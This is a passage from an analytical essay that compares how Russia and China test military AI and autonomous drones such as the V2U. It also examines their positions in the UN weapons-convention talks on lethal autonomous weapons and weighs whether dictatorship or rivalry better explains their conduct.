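The Soviet and Russian cases are a poor guide to China. Soviet advisers helped set up China's arms industry in the 1950s, but the two countries now get their military AI in different ways. Russia adapts other countries' open models, including China's Qwen and DeepSeek, and builds drones around foreign chips. China has its own leading AI companies, and civilian firms and universities supply much of the PLA's software. Parts shortages and reliance on smuggled chips can explain some Russian haste but would explain much less in China.

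The larger difference is that Russia is at war. It needs drones urgently, and it can learn within days whether a change works. China has more time to test, if its leaders choose to use it, but it is not fighting an enemy whose jamming and camouflage would expose flaws in its weapons. In that respect it is closer to the position of the Uran-9's designers before the robot's trial in Syria. The PLA could therefore test for longer than Russia and still learn less about how its weapons would behave in a war.

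The absence of known Chinese failures is hard to interpret for the same reason. Outsiders know about the V2U because Ukrainians recovered wreckage from it, and no foreign army is recovering Chinese military drones.

Both countries are still dictatorships, and many Soviet testers would recognise Chinese experts' complaints about standards. These similarities are a reason to look for the same problems in China, but they aren't evidence that the problems exist there.

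### Positions in international talks

The main forum for these questions is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts under the treaty (the CCW GGE on LAWS) has been drafting text on lethal autonomous weapons. As of December 2025, its *Rolling Text* (2025) would have had states test and evaluate these weapons to understand what they could and could not do, and review any later change that significantly affected how a weapon finds and selects targets. Removing the V2U's modem would presumably have counted as such a change.

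Russia accepts testing in principle but rejects any outside standard for it. In a 2025 paper for the UN Secretary-General, Russia recommended comprehensive tests at every stage of a weapon's life, including in realistic conditions, and criteria for deciding when a weapon is ready. It counted testing in a "real operation environment" as one way for humans to keep control. It also wanted an operator to be able to stop a mission in an emergency, which is impossible with a V2U that has no radio. But Russia presented these as measures that states could take, and insisted that each state choose its own methods of control, which need not be direct. Its list also includes limits on targets, area and flying time, which a V2U might have in its software.

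The Russian paper also rejected "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" as concepts for the talks, saying they have no general relation to law, even though it named greater reliability as a means of control. Russia was willing to call reliability an engineering goal but not a legal duty by which others could judge its weapons. According to Mako, Russia says it reviews the legality of new weapons under its own procedures, as a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires, but no outsider can check those reviews.

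China's position sounds stricter. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", after states had agreed on working definitions and on what the rules should cover. This condition lets China support a treaty without having to negotiate one until states agree on what to ban. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* warns against treating Beijing as a leading defender of the law because of this position. In a working paper, China (2025) also promised that military AI would comply with humanitarian law and minimise accidental civilian casualties.

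In March 2026 a Chinese defence spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the American defence department had demanded unrestricted use of companies' AI. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* quotes him as warning against algorithms with the power "to determine life and death". His remarks are weak evidence of the Chinese army's own practice, because he was criticising a competitor. Still, a Chinese diplomat repeated the commitment at the military AI summit whose declaration China declined to sign, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

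The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiations. They agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the Russians would not accept "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions" on the last night, and both terms had been removed from the text by 3.30 on Saturday morning. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but newspapers also described Russia as the main obstacle.

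The two dictatorships voted differently, and the democracies were also divided. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* ("The killer robots are already here"), a Romanian report based on the Guardian's, lists China and Iran with Ukraine and European states among those open to a new protocol. The United States hesitated, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea preferred a non-binding agreement. In September, American and Russian delegates had both worked to remove a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine. China risked little by being open to a protocol when Russia was certain to object, so its position is weak evidence about how it tests military AI. But these divisions are evidence against the expectation that a state's political system predicts its attitude to rules.

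### Which view the evidence favours

For Russia, the argument about rivalry is most useful for explaining why software is taking over. Jamming gave the V2U's designers a strong reason to remove the operator's link. Ukraine, which has an elected government, is automating its drones under the same pressure. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes AI that helps with navigation and with recognising and tracking targets, in a country with no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. Russian leaders also talk about AI as a race. In April 2025 Putin spoke about who would master these technologies first, according to T2COM (2025), a US Army command that thinks Russia's AI sector is lagging. But war is a much stronger pressure than peacetime competition, so Russia's and Ukraine's conduct may not predict what Moscow or Washington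 would do without a war.

Some evidence also supports the favourable view of Russian testing. Russia tried the Molniya at the front and paid for mass production only after it had worked, and the V2U's designers changed it within months. Russia learns quickly this way, losing cheap drones in the process. But the faults the army corrects are those that stop a drone from reaching its target, so if it does not count attacking a market as a fault, more trials will not prevent such attacks.

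Dictatorship probably matters here, because nobody in Russia outside the state can demand an inquiry into a V2U attack, and the defence exemption in the draft AI law would keep it that way. It is harder to argue that dictatorships test less, since Russia uses its AI drones in enormous numbers and Chinese experts have criticised their own army's testing in print. Governments seem to differ more in what they want their tests to measure than in how much they test. Mako thinks Ukraine uses AI with more restraint than Russia does, which would fit this pattern, but he gives no error rates for either side. Ukraine also has another reason for restraint, because much of the fighting takes place among its own people.

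The V2U is evidence against the idea that rulers will refuse to let machines decide when to fire. In 2019 Russian specialists had written that only a human operator could make that decision. Putin has tightened his hold on AI policy through a presidential commission, set up in February 2026, whose members include the defence minister and the head of the security service. But he may care very little about who controls a three-kilogram warhead over Sumy. Distrust of commanders can also lead a ruler to favour machines. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul write that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command, and they describe a growing interest in AI that assists and speeds up decisions.

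Russia has a similar project, a decision aid called Svod for commanders at the front. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia is rolling out an AI command system called Svod*, it is supposed to make up for slow, rigid command and a shortage of experienced junior officers. But inexperienced officers are the least likely to notice when the software is wrong.

Secrecy limits these judgements differently for Russia and China. Russia's ten-year armament programme is secret, and almost everything known about the V2U comes through Ukrainian sources. Ukrainians can examine the drones that jamming, gunfire or a fault brought down, but those that hit their targets blew up. The recovered drones are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often the software succeeds, and they could make Russian drones look worse than they are. They can still show what parts a drone had and whether an operator could communicate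 with it.

The evidence on China is too weak to favour any of the four views with confidence. The journal articles' descriptions of poor testing fit the argument about dictatorship, but the fact that they could be published weakens it. The tenders show an army preparing to fight the United States, which fits the argument about rivalry, but an army can prepare for a rival carefully. Outsiders know what the PLA wants AI to do and what some Chinese experts fear, but without wreckage or a published trial they know very little about what happens on its test ranges.
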